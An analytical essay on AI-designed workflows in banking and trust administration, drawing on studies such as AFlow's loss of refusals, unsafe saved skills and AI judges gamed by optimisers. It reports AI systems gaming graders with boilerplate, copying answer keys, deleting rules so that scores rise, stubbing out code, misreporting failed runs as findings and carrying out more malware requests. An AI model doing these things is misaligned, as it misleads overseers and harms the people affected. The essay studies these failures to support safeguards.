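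Even so, 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) got past the tests and the reviewers. In one, the port kept a placeholder limit labeled temporary in a code comment. That limit cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects reached it. Sumner's team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

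Sumner did a good deal of the design himself. He spent about three hours working out the translation rules with the model, read them through, and tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. Then he watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. Two minutes into the main run, agents began setting aside and discarding each other's unfinished work. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, the model replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Each time, he had the workflow's instructions changed instead of fixing the code by hand. So Bun is good evidence for letting AI draft workflows while an expert watches and corrects them, but much weaker evidence for leaving the design to AI.

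A bank could check a rewrite of its loan software in much the same way, by running last year's applications through both versions and comparing the decisions. This comparison would not help with a new workflow meant to decide differently, because it would show which decisions had changed but not whether they had improved.

Anthropic's evidence comes almost entirely from software, and none of its accounts describes a bank or other regulated firm using dynamic workflows. Anthropic also suggests uses outside software, such as ranking 80 résumés for a job and double-checking the top ten. Under that design, a good candidate whom the agents wrongly ranked fortieth would not get a second look, just as Ortiz did not.

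### When AI designs the checks as well

Research outside Anthropic supports its worry that models prefer their own results, though the size of the bias varies a lot between models. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) had four models judge how AI agents handled customer complaints. All four favoured agents from their own model family, though GPT-5's preference was much weaker than the others'. By contrast, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no such preference in the one model that judged its own summaries. The scores it gave them were within 1.5 points of the other judges' scores.

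Anthropic's remedy is to have a separate agent check the work in a fresh session. This helps if the first agent has talked itself into a conclusion, but it may not help if models favor text they recognize as their own. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models do give such text higher scores, and that the effect tracks how predictable they find the text. A fresh copy of the same model finds the same text predictable. According to the survey, using a panel of different models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Anthropic's example of a workflow choosing between models is a choice between Sonnet and Opus, which are both Claude models.

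Even a checker with no bias towards its own work would depend on whoever wrote its instructions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested checking agents that could gather evidence for themselves. In one case, the checker confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved. When its prompt included a false warning attributed to an expert, it confirmed the 200 rows again but rejected the job anyway, and the score fell from 0.99 to 0.70. The warning made the checker too harsh, and a false reassurance could presumably make it too lenient. An AI designer that tells a checker to "confirm that the refusal letter complies" may get a different verdict from one that tells it to find what is wrong with the letter.

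The designer can also set up a test badly and then accept the result. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but gave them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A second agent that only checked the count would not have caught the mistake. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later found that none of six models, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

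*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that a checker should grade signals recorded in outside systems instead of an agent's account of what it did. Bun's tests are close to such signals. A bank has some too. Its ledger can show whether a payment arrived, and its mail log can show whether Ortiz's letter went out, but neither shows whether the letter gave the true reason for refusing her. For duties like giving the true reason, a bank that lets AI design the work should have a person write the check, or at least approve its wording.

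### What the script records

A generated script is much better for an auditor than a long conversation in which a model decides each step as it goes. One file contains the order of the steps, the agents' instructions and the stopping conditions. A user can compare it line by line with the script of an earlier run. The runtime also prevents scripts from reading the clock or drawing random numbers, so that a relaunched run repeats the same calls to agents.

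However, a run may depart from its script. If the script names a model that the organisation does not allow, Claude Code substitutes another. If an agent fails, the run may continue without it. An auditor would therefore need the saved results as well as the script. On a local machine, Claude Code keeps both in a folder in the user's home directory, so a bank would have to collect them.

Rerunning a script also doesn't necessarily reproduce the original decision. Within the same session, Claude Code returns the saved answers of the agents that had finished, but in a new session the agents start over and may answer differently. And since the script is the same for every application it processes, by Han's measure it adds nothing to the record of which route Ortiz's application took.

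The script shows what the model chose but not why. A reader can see that one agent reviews each file, but not whether the model considered using two or chose one to save money. The conversation around the script may include reasons, but like those in the Meta-Harness log, they need checking. If a supervisor asks why a step exists, someone at the bank may have to work out an answer afterward.

The same request may also produce a different script the next day, so validators who approved Monday's script would not have reviewed Tuesday's. A bank can avoid this by saving Monday's script and running only that one. The AI has then drafted the workflow but no longer redesigns it, and validators can treat the script like any other program. Anthropic suggests that people who share a saved workflow may want the model to use it as a template, for flexibility, instead of running it exactly as written.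 If a bank did this, the validators' approval would no longer hold, because the model could change the script they had reviewed.

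## An optimised workflow that stopped refusing: the AFlow safety experiment

If a bank saves one AI-written workflow and runs only that version, its validators have something stable to test, but they still have to decide what to test for. In one experiment, the designer scored a workflow on how well it did its tasks, but not on whether it refused harmful requests. The workflow got better at the tasks and stopped refusing most harmful requests.

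*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports this experiment as part of a study of "misevolution", its term for harmful side effects that appear when AI agents improve themselves. The study covers changes to a model's weights, memory, tools and workflow. The workflow experiment is the closest to a bank's situation, because the model stayed the same, nobody attacked it, and the practice tasks were harmless.

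### Before and after twenty rounds

AFlow, the search program that edits a workflow and builds on the versions that score well, began with a one-step workflow that asked the model for an answer. The model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an older open-weight model from Alibaba. AFlow ran for 20 rounds on problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of ordinary programming exercises, and Shao and colleagues kept the version that scored best.

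Shao and colleagues then tested safety separately. They ran the original workflow and the winning one on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of 160 requests for eight kinds of malicious software. GPT-4o graded the responses on a scale from clear refusal to fully working malicious code.

| | Original single step | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming problems solved | 81.6% | 93.3% |
| Harmful requests refused | 36.3% (58 of 160) | 5.6% (9 of 160) |
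| Harmful requests carried out (attack success rate) | 54.4% (87 of 160) | 83.1% (133 of 160) |

The remaining responses fell in between, such as irrelevant or incomplete code. By the only measure AFlow had, the search was a success.

### Why three attempts looked harmless

In the winning workflow, the model generates three independent solutions and then selects one. Engineers call this an ensemble, a standard way to get more consistent answers.

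The problem arose because the workflow put the same request three times to a model that refuses only some of the time. Code may be easier to inspect than a model's weights, but a validator reading this code would have found no faulty line, such as a deleted check or an instruction to ignore safety.

Some arithmetic illustrates this. If each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the others, and the workflow refuses only when all three attempts do, it refuses with probability

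0.363³ ≈ 0.048,

or about 4.8%. That would be roughly 8 of the 160 requests, and the measured number was 9.

The match is closer than it should be, because the attempts are probably not independent. The same model answers the same request each time, with its randomness set low, and some requests are more blatant than others. If the model always refused the same 58 requests, the refusal rate would stay at 36.3% after three attempts. Partial dependence would give a rate between 4.8% and 36.3%. The optimised workflow may also have made each attempt less likely to end in refusal, but Shao and colleagues report only its final answers, so we can't tell whether it did.

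The calculation also assumes that the model always picks a solution over a refusal. A workflow that took a majority vote would refuse whenever at least two attempts did, which would happen 30% of the time if the attempts were independent. On these assumptions, the drop in refusals comes mostly from how the workflow chooses an answer rather than from the number of attempts.

Shao and colleagues also attribute the result to how the workflow chooses between solutions. It told the model to pick the most consistent solution, which the model took to mean the one most consistent with the request. In their published example, two solutions only simulated a key harmful step, while the third contained code for it. The model chose the third because it was more complete. None of the three was a refusal, so the example explains the rise in successful attacks better than the fall in refusals. The two accounts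 are still compatible. Three attempts rarely all end in refusal, and the model then tends to choose the most thorough answer, which is what a programmer with an honest request would want.

The result also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that optimised workflows mostly draw out what a model can already do, since this model carried out more than half of the harmful requests from the start.

### What the search had no reason to keep

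AFlow compares workflows by their score, G. The search favours a new workflow with a higher G than the old one, even if it refuses a smaller share of harmful requests. The refusal rate might have risen by luck, but nothing in the search stopped it from falling, because a search does not protect a property that its objective leaves out.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, state the same point as a rule: "Utility Does Not Authorize Promotion". A high score shows that a change is useful, but it does not give permission to use the change more widely. They add that usefulness and safety need not conflict. However, repeated selection for usefulness alone can keep changes whose safety nobody has checked.

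Nobody has run this experiment on a lending workflow, so what follows is an inference. The hypothetical bank tells its credit agent to refer an application to a loan officer whenever the documents contradict each other. The agent does so in 70% of such cases. A search for a workflow that decides more applications within the hour finds that making three assessments and choosing the most complete one works better than making a single assessment. A referral is not a complete assessment, so a case reaches the officer only if all three attempts refer it. If the attempts are independent, the officer now sees about 34 of every 100 applications with contradictory documents (0.7³), instead of 70.

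The instruction to refer such cases is still there, word for word. The stop for loans above $25,000 also still works, because the code enforces it. Banks should worry more about what they rely on the model itself to do, such as refusing, referring a case or expressing uncertainty.

### How far one experiment can go

The model in the experiment is old, and it refused only about a third of harmful requests to begin with. On the same arithmetic, a model that refuses 99% of them would still refuse 97% after three attempts, so repeated attempts might do little to weaken a well-guarded model. Its refusal rate could still fall sharply for other reasons. In the memory part of their study, Shao and colleagues gave a larger coding model strategies it had distilled from ordinary software tasks, and its refusal rate on the same benchmark fell from 99.4% to 54.4%.

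The researchers tested one optimiser, one winning workflow and one safety benchmark. They did not report safety after each round, so the fall in refusals could have come from a single edit or from several. Refusals also depend on the surrounding set-up, even without optimisation. In another test on the same benchmark, the same Qwen model refused 46.3% of requests before it had accumulated any memory, ten points more than the single-step workflow. The 31-point fall is still much larger than that difference.

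The experiment's biggest gap for deciding who should design workflows is that it didn't include a human-designed workflow for comparison. A programmer told only to raise the coding score might well have had the model make three attempts and choose one, since this is a standard technique. So the experiment doesn't show that AI designers are more careless than people. It is good evidence against approving any workflow, whoever designed it, based on the score used to tune it.

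### Unsafe procedures that agents save for later

More recent work covers a wider range of systems, including the many agents that now save procedures from past tasks, called skills, and reuse them. A skill is in effect a small workflow that an agent writes for its own later use. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. A user asks an agent to install a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard set-up. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent installs the same script.

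Mao and colleagues built 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Nine tasks in each are malicious and nine are related but harmless, in alternating blocks of three, and the agent updates its skills after every block. The experimenters then wipe everything except the saved skills and give the agent three harmless tasks in a new session. Agents that had saved no skills caused almost no harm on these last tasks, which suggests that any harm there comes from the skills.

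The researchers tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the same underlying model in each. All 21 saved unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in a new session and 15 then caused harm. Learning made the agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but more likely to carry out malicious ones in 17. A bank that ranked the methods only by usefulness would have missed the added risk.

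Unlike the AFlow result, this one depends on malicious tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%.

Their remedy, SafeEvolve, checks each skill twice. When the agent writes a skill, one AI model scores its risk and marks the unsafe parts, and another may delete or narrow those parts but never add anything. When a later task looks for skills, the system ranks them by usefulness minus risk, and it retires those that keep leading to harm. A variant called SafeEvolve-UP also checks that a repaired skill still does its harmless work. Mao and colleagues tested both on one agent, OpenClaw, with two learning methods:

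| In the new session | Unsafe skill retrieved | Harm caused | Harmless work completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| Same controls, judging usefulness only | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

In the second row, controls based only on usefulness removed more than half of the harm and raised the amount of work completed, which suggests that safety need not always be an explicit goal. But they left most of the unsafe skills available, and a later task could still trigger them. SafeEvolve removed far more of these skills but considerably reduced the useful work completed. SafeEvolve-UP recovered most of the lost work and caused harm in about two more tasks out of 150 than SafeEvolve did.

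### When an AI judge keeps the score

HumanEval problems have tests that a program either passes or fails. A bank optimising its refusal letters has no such tests, so it might ask an AI model to grade the letters. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of using AI models as graders in production, where AI systems repeatedly rewrote the instructions of agents reviewing contracts and compliance documents.

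In one case, the optimiser found that the judge favoured explanations containing certain terms, so it had the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding defects.

In another, agents with access to files found the expected answers in saved results from earlier tests and copied them. They scored 47 out of 47, while agents given the same instructions in a sealed environment scored 68.1%. The perfect score revealed the copying because one of the 47 cases was impossible. Its answer key mistakenly treated a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal compliance violation, which no honest analysis would do. Wahi now includes impossible cases on purpose.

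In the example that should worry a bank most, an import error had labelled an agreement as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the label and marked the agent's answer as wrong. The optimiser then raised the score by deleting the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

Attempts to improve the judge had limited success. Its exact agreement with the reference scores on a code-quality task fell from 46.3% to 42.6% after four rounds of rewriting its grading rules. Making it write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi's evidence is a practitioner's report on private systems. It covers one family of models and mostly fewer than 20 test cases per task, so the percentages are rough, but the episodes are specific enough to take seriously.

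### Putting safety into the objective

Including refusals in AFlow's score would help, but how much depends on their weight. Let the combined score be G + wR, where G is the score on programming problems, R is the refusal rate and w is the weight on refusals. The winning workflow gained 11.7 points on programming problems and lost 30.7 points on refusals, so it still beats the original whenever w is below 11.7/30.7, or about 0.38. A bank that chose a weight of 0.3 could truthfully say that safety was part of the objective and still get the same workflow. A very high weight causes a different problem, since a lender that rewards referrals too heavily will send its loan officers more cases than they can handle.

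Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, compared the two approaches in model training. Three small models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at first, but only about 70–75% after 500 steps of training themselves on other tasks. Liu and colleagues tried adding a reward for safe answers. They also tried keeping the features that produce refusals, less than 2% of the total, close to their original values. The second method preserved safety substantially better, with little loss of ability. A bank that rents its model can't use it, and the finding may not carry over to workflows, but this result suggests that fixing a property in place works better than rewarding the optimiser for keeping it.

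A safety score also needs a grader. If the grader is an AI judge, Wahi's optimiser shows what may happen to it.

Shao and colleagues tried a smaller repair. They added an instruction telling the model to avoid unsafe solutions at the step where it chooses among the three. Refusals rose from 5.6% to 13.1%, and the attack success rate fell from 83.1% to 77.5%, so most of the loss remained. They call this a "patch-style" fix because people can apply it only after finding the fault, and nobody can predict which steps a search will add.

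### Rules that the search cannot change

A bank could instead make safety a fixed requirement, accepting a new workflow only if G rises and R stays at or above a set floor. With a floor of 36.3%, the winning workflow would have failed whatever its programming score. Shao and colleagues similarly recommend that deployed agents run a safety test on every modified component before it goes live, keep an approved version to return to, and have a person review any attempt to change the safety constraints. They did not test these recommendations.

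Wahi did use fixed rules in practice. Each proposed change first goes through simple checks on its size and content, which the AI reviewer cannot overrule. The system then reruns the tests and undoes any change that lowers the score. Over about 50 rounds, it rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the AI reviewer and then made the agent worse, in one case cutting its pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

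The tally is slightly inflated. Two of the rejections happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the rules did, and another is an incident that, by Wahi's own account, only a human audit caught. Some of the reruns also rely on an AI judge, so they might not stop a change that raised the judge's scores without improving the workflow.

The designer must also be unable to change the rules. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own core, with guards that keep its ordinary editing tools away from the files that govern it. The system also audits any change of AI model, because switching models can alter what a system refuses even when the task looks the same. A bank should audit these changes too if its search may swap in a cheaper model.

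A fixed rule protects only what somebody thought to list. For example, a minimum refusal rate for harmful requests would not reveal that contradictory loan documents had stopped reaching the loan officer. Testing each agent separately is not enough either, because some failures appear only when several controls interact. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) argues that using a safe model at each step does not make the whole workflow safe, and proposes one shared limit on rare, extreme risks across all the steps.

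The test cases need protection too. If a bank reruns the same safety test every night and keeps whichever workflow passes, the search can settle on workflows that pass those cases but are unsafe on others. Wahi's system therefore keeps some cases hidden from the models that propose changes.

Running a hundred invented loan applications with contradictory documents through the old and new versions of the workflow would reveal the missing referrals in an afternoon. But someone who knows why those referrals matter has to think of writing such applications.

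## A trust company's payment procedure: the arguments for human designers

In *Before You Let AI Run You Workflows, Ask Yourself Two Questions* (2026), Santamarina argues that using AI-written workflows in regulated finance should depend on knowing why a safeguard matters. The people who approve a workflow should be able to say why each step exists.

His example is a trust company, which manages money for other people, called beneficiaries. Under a discretionary trust, the company decides whether to pay a beneficiary and how much. The company gives its written procedures to an AI system, which infers a workflow for these payments, with steps, decision rules, data checks and approval gates. A trust officer and a compliance analyst review and approve the workflow before it goes live.

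Suppose a man has left $2 million in such a trust for his daughter Ruth, and whatever remains at her death goes to his grandson Leo. Ruth asks for $60,000 to repair her roof. The workflow determines whether anyone looks at her other income before paying, and whether anyone considers what the payment would leave for Leo.

Santamarina's advice to settle the steps of regulated work in advance suits his employer, Pegasystems, which sells workflow software. He offers the advice as a practitioner's observation and gives no data, so readers can judge it only by its reasoning.

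### Two questions about the same workflow

Santamarina asks how a workflow came to look as it does (design time) and how it handles each request (run time). A firm can do well on one question and badly on the other. He describes two ways to design a workflow and three ways to run it, and ranks the combinations roughly like this:

| Design | Execution | His assessment |
|---|---|---|
| People decide and AI helps | Deterministic: the same steps in the same order | Lowest risk, and where regulated work belongs |
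| AI proposes and people approve | Deterministic | Works if the review was real; the firm can audit every run |
| Well-governed individual workflows | An AI layer chooses which ones to run | A hidden risk that most firms overlook |
| No fixed workflow | AI works out the steps for each request | From high risk to "indefensible" for regulated work |

The trust company is in the second row, where the design risk is moderate to high, depending on the review. He also points out that the design isn't repeatable even when the execution is. But two consultants who read the same manual would also draw different workflows. The company's real difficulty is that it has no better explanation to give a regulator than that the AI suggested these steps.

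Santamarina's follow-up article, *Your AI Workflows Look Governed. Are They?*, is stricter. He sorts workflows by whether they carry out a regulated activity, produce documents for the regulatory record, feed a regulated outcome through an AI layer, or do none of these, like scheduling meetings. Firms can use as much AI as they like for the last kind. Trust distributions come first on his list of regulated activities, for which AI may assist a human designer but not propose the whole workflow. This rules out the arrangement in his own example, which he accepted in the first article if the review was real. He doesn't explain the change. Perhaps he doubts that many reviews are real, and studies of reviewers give that doubt some support.

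Neither article covers a workflow that AI redesigns every night and that runs deterministically the next day. An auditor who checked only how such a workflow runs would find nothing wrong with it.

### Approved workflows under an unapproved layer

The third row of the table contains what Santamarina calls "downstream entanglement". A trust officer asks an AI system to research a client's tax position before she decides on a payment. The system runs several approved, deterministic research workflows, but it chooses which ones to run, in what order and with what data. Six months later, a beneficiary challenges the payment. The company can show that every workflow ran correctly. Its log records which ones the AI chose, but not why it chose them for that client.

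The number of possible routes grows quickly. If the layer can run any of n workflows in any order, without repeats, the number of possible sequences is

Σ n!/(n − k)!, for k from 1 to n.

The company has approved six workflows and put 1,956 possible combinations into use. Han found that rearranging agents can change their verdicts, so some of these combinations could well lead to different payments.

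A trust officer who did the research herself would also choose what to look up, and six months later she might remember less than the AI's log contains. An AI layer is therefore not obviously worse than an unaided officer. But six signed approvals can make the whole arrangement look approved when it isn't. Santamarina suggests replacing the AI's choices with fixed rules or limiting which workflows it may connect. If people fix the order in advance, only one of the 1,956 possible sequences remains, and reviewers can examine it like any other workflow.

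### Reasons for each step

People who design a workflow can say why they put each step in it. An analyst who added a check on Ruth's other income can explain that the terms of the trust require it, and a regulator can question that explanation until it is clear whether it holds up. Bulycheva and Schmedders make a related argument about law firms that use AI to review contracts. If people lay out the steps, from extracting the clauses to a senior lawyer's signature, the firm can tell a client exactly how it reached its recommendation.

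The law firm example supports fixed workflows more than it supports human designers, since a fixed workflow leaves the same trail whoever designed it. Many inherited procedures also exist for reasons nobody remembers. A trust company may require two signatures on payments above $50,000 because of a fraud that no current employee has heard of, or because a manager copied the figure from a previous employer. An AI system that infers the workflow from the manual will copy the threshold too, but it can also explain each step, as the designer in Meta-Harness did in its log.

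Someone would have to check those explanations, but people also make up plausible reasons when an examiner asks about a procedure they inherited. So a company needs a record of reasons that somebody has checked. A human designer is a good source for that record, but an AI draft could also prompt a company to write its first one.

### Someone who answers for the design

A regulator can fine a person or ban them from the industry. Human workers have an accountability structure that "just isn't there for synthetic agents", according to a reply to *Before You Let AI Run Your Workflows, Ask Yourself Two Questions*, a short version of Santamarina's article on the Pegasystems forum.

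Approving a workflow may be enough to make a person accountable for it, though. A trust officer who signs the workflow answers for it whether or not she designed it, and some regulators hold executives personally liable for systems they didn't design.

CFA Institute's blog post *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026) helps explain what her signature would have to cover. The post gives its author's opinion, not necessarily the Institute's. The code of CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers and analysts, requires members to have a reasonable and adequate basis for their investment actions. When a manager picks a trade, that basis is the case for the trade, but when an agent rebalances a portfolio at 3:07 a.m., no person has a reason for the particular trade. The post argues that the reasonable basis then moves to the design of the system: its limits, thresholds and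 rules for calling in a person.

The post describes a hypothetical portfolio that slowly builds up too much of one kind of risk, although no single trade breaks a limit. To find out who is accountable, investigators would have to ask who chose the limits. Leo could face a similar problem. If the workflow sends payments above $10,000 to the trust officer, Ruth could ask for $9,000 every month and every payment would comply. The trust would then run out of money in under 19 years if its investments earned nothing.

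This argument makes careless delegation harder to defend. If the basis for each payment lies in the design, whoever approves an AI's design needs a reasonable basis for the design itself, and the fact that an AI proposed it isn't enough. But the argument doesn't require that person to have created it. A portfolio manager can properly buy shares on an analyst's suggestion after studying the analyst's case for them.

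A human designer doesn't guarantee control either. The CFA Institute post cites Two Sigma, an investment firm that settled charges for $90 million in January 2025. One of its researchers had altered live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight.

### Whose interests the steps protect

A workflow also determines whose interests get attention. If Ruth's request sets off five checks on the roofer's invoice and none on Leo's share, the company has favoured one beneficiary over another without anyone deciding to. This could easily happen if an AI infers the steps from a manual mostly about dealing with applicants, because Leo never applies for anything. The CFA Institute post recommends that firms treat limits and escalation rules as governance decisions rather than technical settings, and approve them as they would investment policy.

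People also neglect those who are absent. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied the process that people designed at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County for debt claims that the defendant doesn't contest. Only 6% of defendants in the court's debt cases respond. Its attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. In an audit of 188 cases that the court had decided in the debt collector's favour, 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the sum the absent defendant was ordered to pay.

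A human designer might forget Leo too, so the argument for human designers is stronger as a claim about authority. Weighing Ruth's interests against Leo's is the trustee's job, and a trustee who lets an AI draft settle the matter by default hasn't done it. The trustee can still use an AI draft and do the job by reading it, noticing that Leo is missing and adding him, even if the AI wrote everything else.

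### Keeping people who can judge a workflow

People who draw up a workflow have to learn its exceptions and the reasons for its rules, and they need this knowledge later to oversee it. If AI helps them, they may learn less than they think. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent research in which people who had fluent AI assistance felt strongly that they understood but learned the least.

Expertise matters most when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed were an AI product's suggestions. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Experience helped a great deal, but it didn't come close to protecting them. (The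 researchers made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong, so the figures may not carry over to a more accurate system.)

On the other hand, most people who oversee a workflow never designed one. A trust company might redesign its payment procedure once in ten years, so its officers must have learned their job mainly by handling requests. The company could preserve this knowledge by having them decide some requests by hand each month. This is a fair reply if the company pays for the practice, but officers learn from neither task if AI both designs the workflow and decides the requests.

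### Shared blind spots

An AI designer and the agents that follow its workflow may make the same mistakes, especially if they run on the same model. For example, models tend to prefer their own output. Trust documents often allow payments for a beneficiary's "maintenance", meaning her living costs. If a model takes the word to mean the upkeep of her house, the workflow it drafts will contain the error. The agent that applies the workflow may well misread the word the same way, and so may a third copy of the model that checks the result.

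Human teams have this problem too, since trust officers who trained at the same firm and read the same manual may share its misunderstandings. The best remedy may be to mix people and AI. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant for the court's checks and tested it with 66 law students, who did half of the reviews with its help and half without. Unaided students were right 78% of the time on the requirement they found hardest, compared with 87% for the assistant alone and 88% for students with the assistant. Students with the assistant beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The margins were small and not statistically significant, but they suggest that people and the assistant make different errors and can correct each other.

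This argument supports having a checker who differs from the designer. A person checking an AI's design meets that condition as well as an AI checking a person's design, provided the person actually does the checking.

### Approval when the proposals double

Having AI propose and people approve would answer most of these arguments if approval worked as intended. Software companies have tried this on a large scale. Programmers normally submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect.

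*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their accepted pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end AI was writing about 90% of them. The developers' own use of AI explains an increase of roughly 50%. The rest reached everyone at once in early 2026, so its cause is harder to identify.

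The share of changes that the company later undid fell slightly. He and colleagues also found no signs of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change. This is good evidence for the compromise, because a large number of bad changes would probably have raised at least one of these measures.

Meanwhile, the number of pull requests roughly tripled but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Even among the changes that people reviewed, the proportion with a comment therefore fell from about 44% to 31%. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end. Human review declined because there were too many changes to review, not because people were more careless with AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared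 changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones drew about 9% more comments.

A company reverts a change only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides to undo it instead of patching it. He and his colleagues warn that the share of changes reverted misses undetected defects, service incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. That share also shrinks when the total number of changes grows. In a trust company, the measure would miss even more. Suppose a new workflow drops the step that considers Leo's share. Ruth gets her money sooner, no software crashes, and Leo, who is nine, doesn't complain. The two people most likely to notice the omission already missed it when they approved the workflow.

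*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider survey of 2,135 public software projects in AI research and development, found a similar but less consistent pattern. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis took into account who had contributed the changes. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to less than 30%. Their rate was already low before they could have used agents, so AI is not the only cause.

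### What reviewers catch and what they miss

Experiments can measure what reviewers overlook, because the researchers know the right answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI's help led them to correct 110 wrong answers but also to give up 23 right ones.

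The cited sources made a large difference when the AI was wrong and the physician had initially been right. Physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer in the sources kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the support themselves, so those who were already wavering may have been more likely to see support.

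The law students who used the assistant in the court experiment also saw citations, and the effect on them was mostly good. They were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than unaided students and about a quarter faster, and they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. In the 18 reviews where the creditor had asked the court for more than its original complaint allowed, students with the assistant rejected 17 of the requests, while students without it rejected 11.

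The two results probably differ because the law students could check more easily. They could open the court filing and see whether it contained the date in question, whereas a physician had to judge whether a textbook passage applied to the case. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research that fits this account. In that research, an AI's explanations reduce over-reliance when checking its answer is easier than doing the task alone, but they can also increase it.

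A compliance analyst reviewing a workflow can quickly confirm that a proposed step matches a paragraph of the manual. But finding a necessary step that both the manual and the proposal omit is about as hard as designing the workflow from scratch. An AI that cites the manual for every step might therefore make reviewers more confident without helping them find missing steps.

Finance managers miss many errors even when the errors are visible on the page. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to find planted errors in five documents. They told some managers that an AI tool had written the drafts, others that an "AI employee" named ALEX-3 had, and others that a human employee named Alex had. The average score with the AI-tool label was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means finding every error with no false alarms.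 The other labels made no detectable difference on average. The time limit must partly explain the low scores, but real reviewers are short of time too.

The label did matter to managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their organisation charts, a practice that 23% of the 1,261 managers in an earlier survey reported. Among managers in this group, calling the author an AI employee instead of a tool lowered the score by 7 points, or about 16%. They also assigned about nine percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and eight more to the AI. The paper is a preliminary draft, and subgroup results are less reliable than those for the whole sample. If this result holds, a company could weaken its reviews just by giving the AI designer a name and a job title.

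A field experiment in lending had a more hopeful result. In Wang, Zhang and Lu's *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation and others could not. Lu describes the outcome, without giving numbers, in *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026). The evaluators who saw the factors didn't disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better cases to disagree about, especially those where its factors seemed to contradict each other. Teams of evaluators and algorithm wrongly rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, though frequent disagreement made decisions worse.

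Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that loan officers at a small-business lender added more profit to an AI's recommendations when the decision used more soft information, which is knowledge of the borrower that is hard to put into data. A trust officer who has met Ruth has this kind of knowledge.

Reviewers can also trust AI too little. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes research on auditors who discount good AI-based advice because they feel their own AI skills are inadequate. *AI Consilium* (2026), summarising randomised trials in medicine, reports that physicians working with AI did not automatically outperform the AI alone. A human approver can therefore make a good proposal worse, and a company shouldn't judge reviewers by how often they object.

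Measuring only their accuracy isn't enough either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who saw an AI's recommendations became more likely to say yes on the same evidence, while their overall performance didn't change.

### Why better AI can mean worse review

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses a formal model to argue that people have less incentive to stay attentive as AI gets better, so a better system can produce worse results in combination with its reviewer. A simple calculation shows the incentive. Checking a step is worth the effort if

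p · d · L > c,

where p is the chance that the step is faulty, d the chance that the reviewer would find the fault, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of checking.

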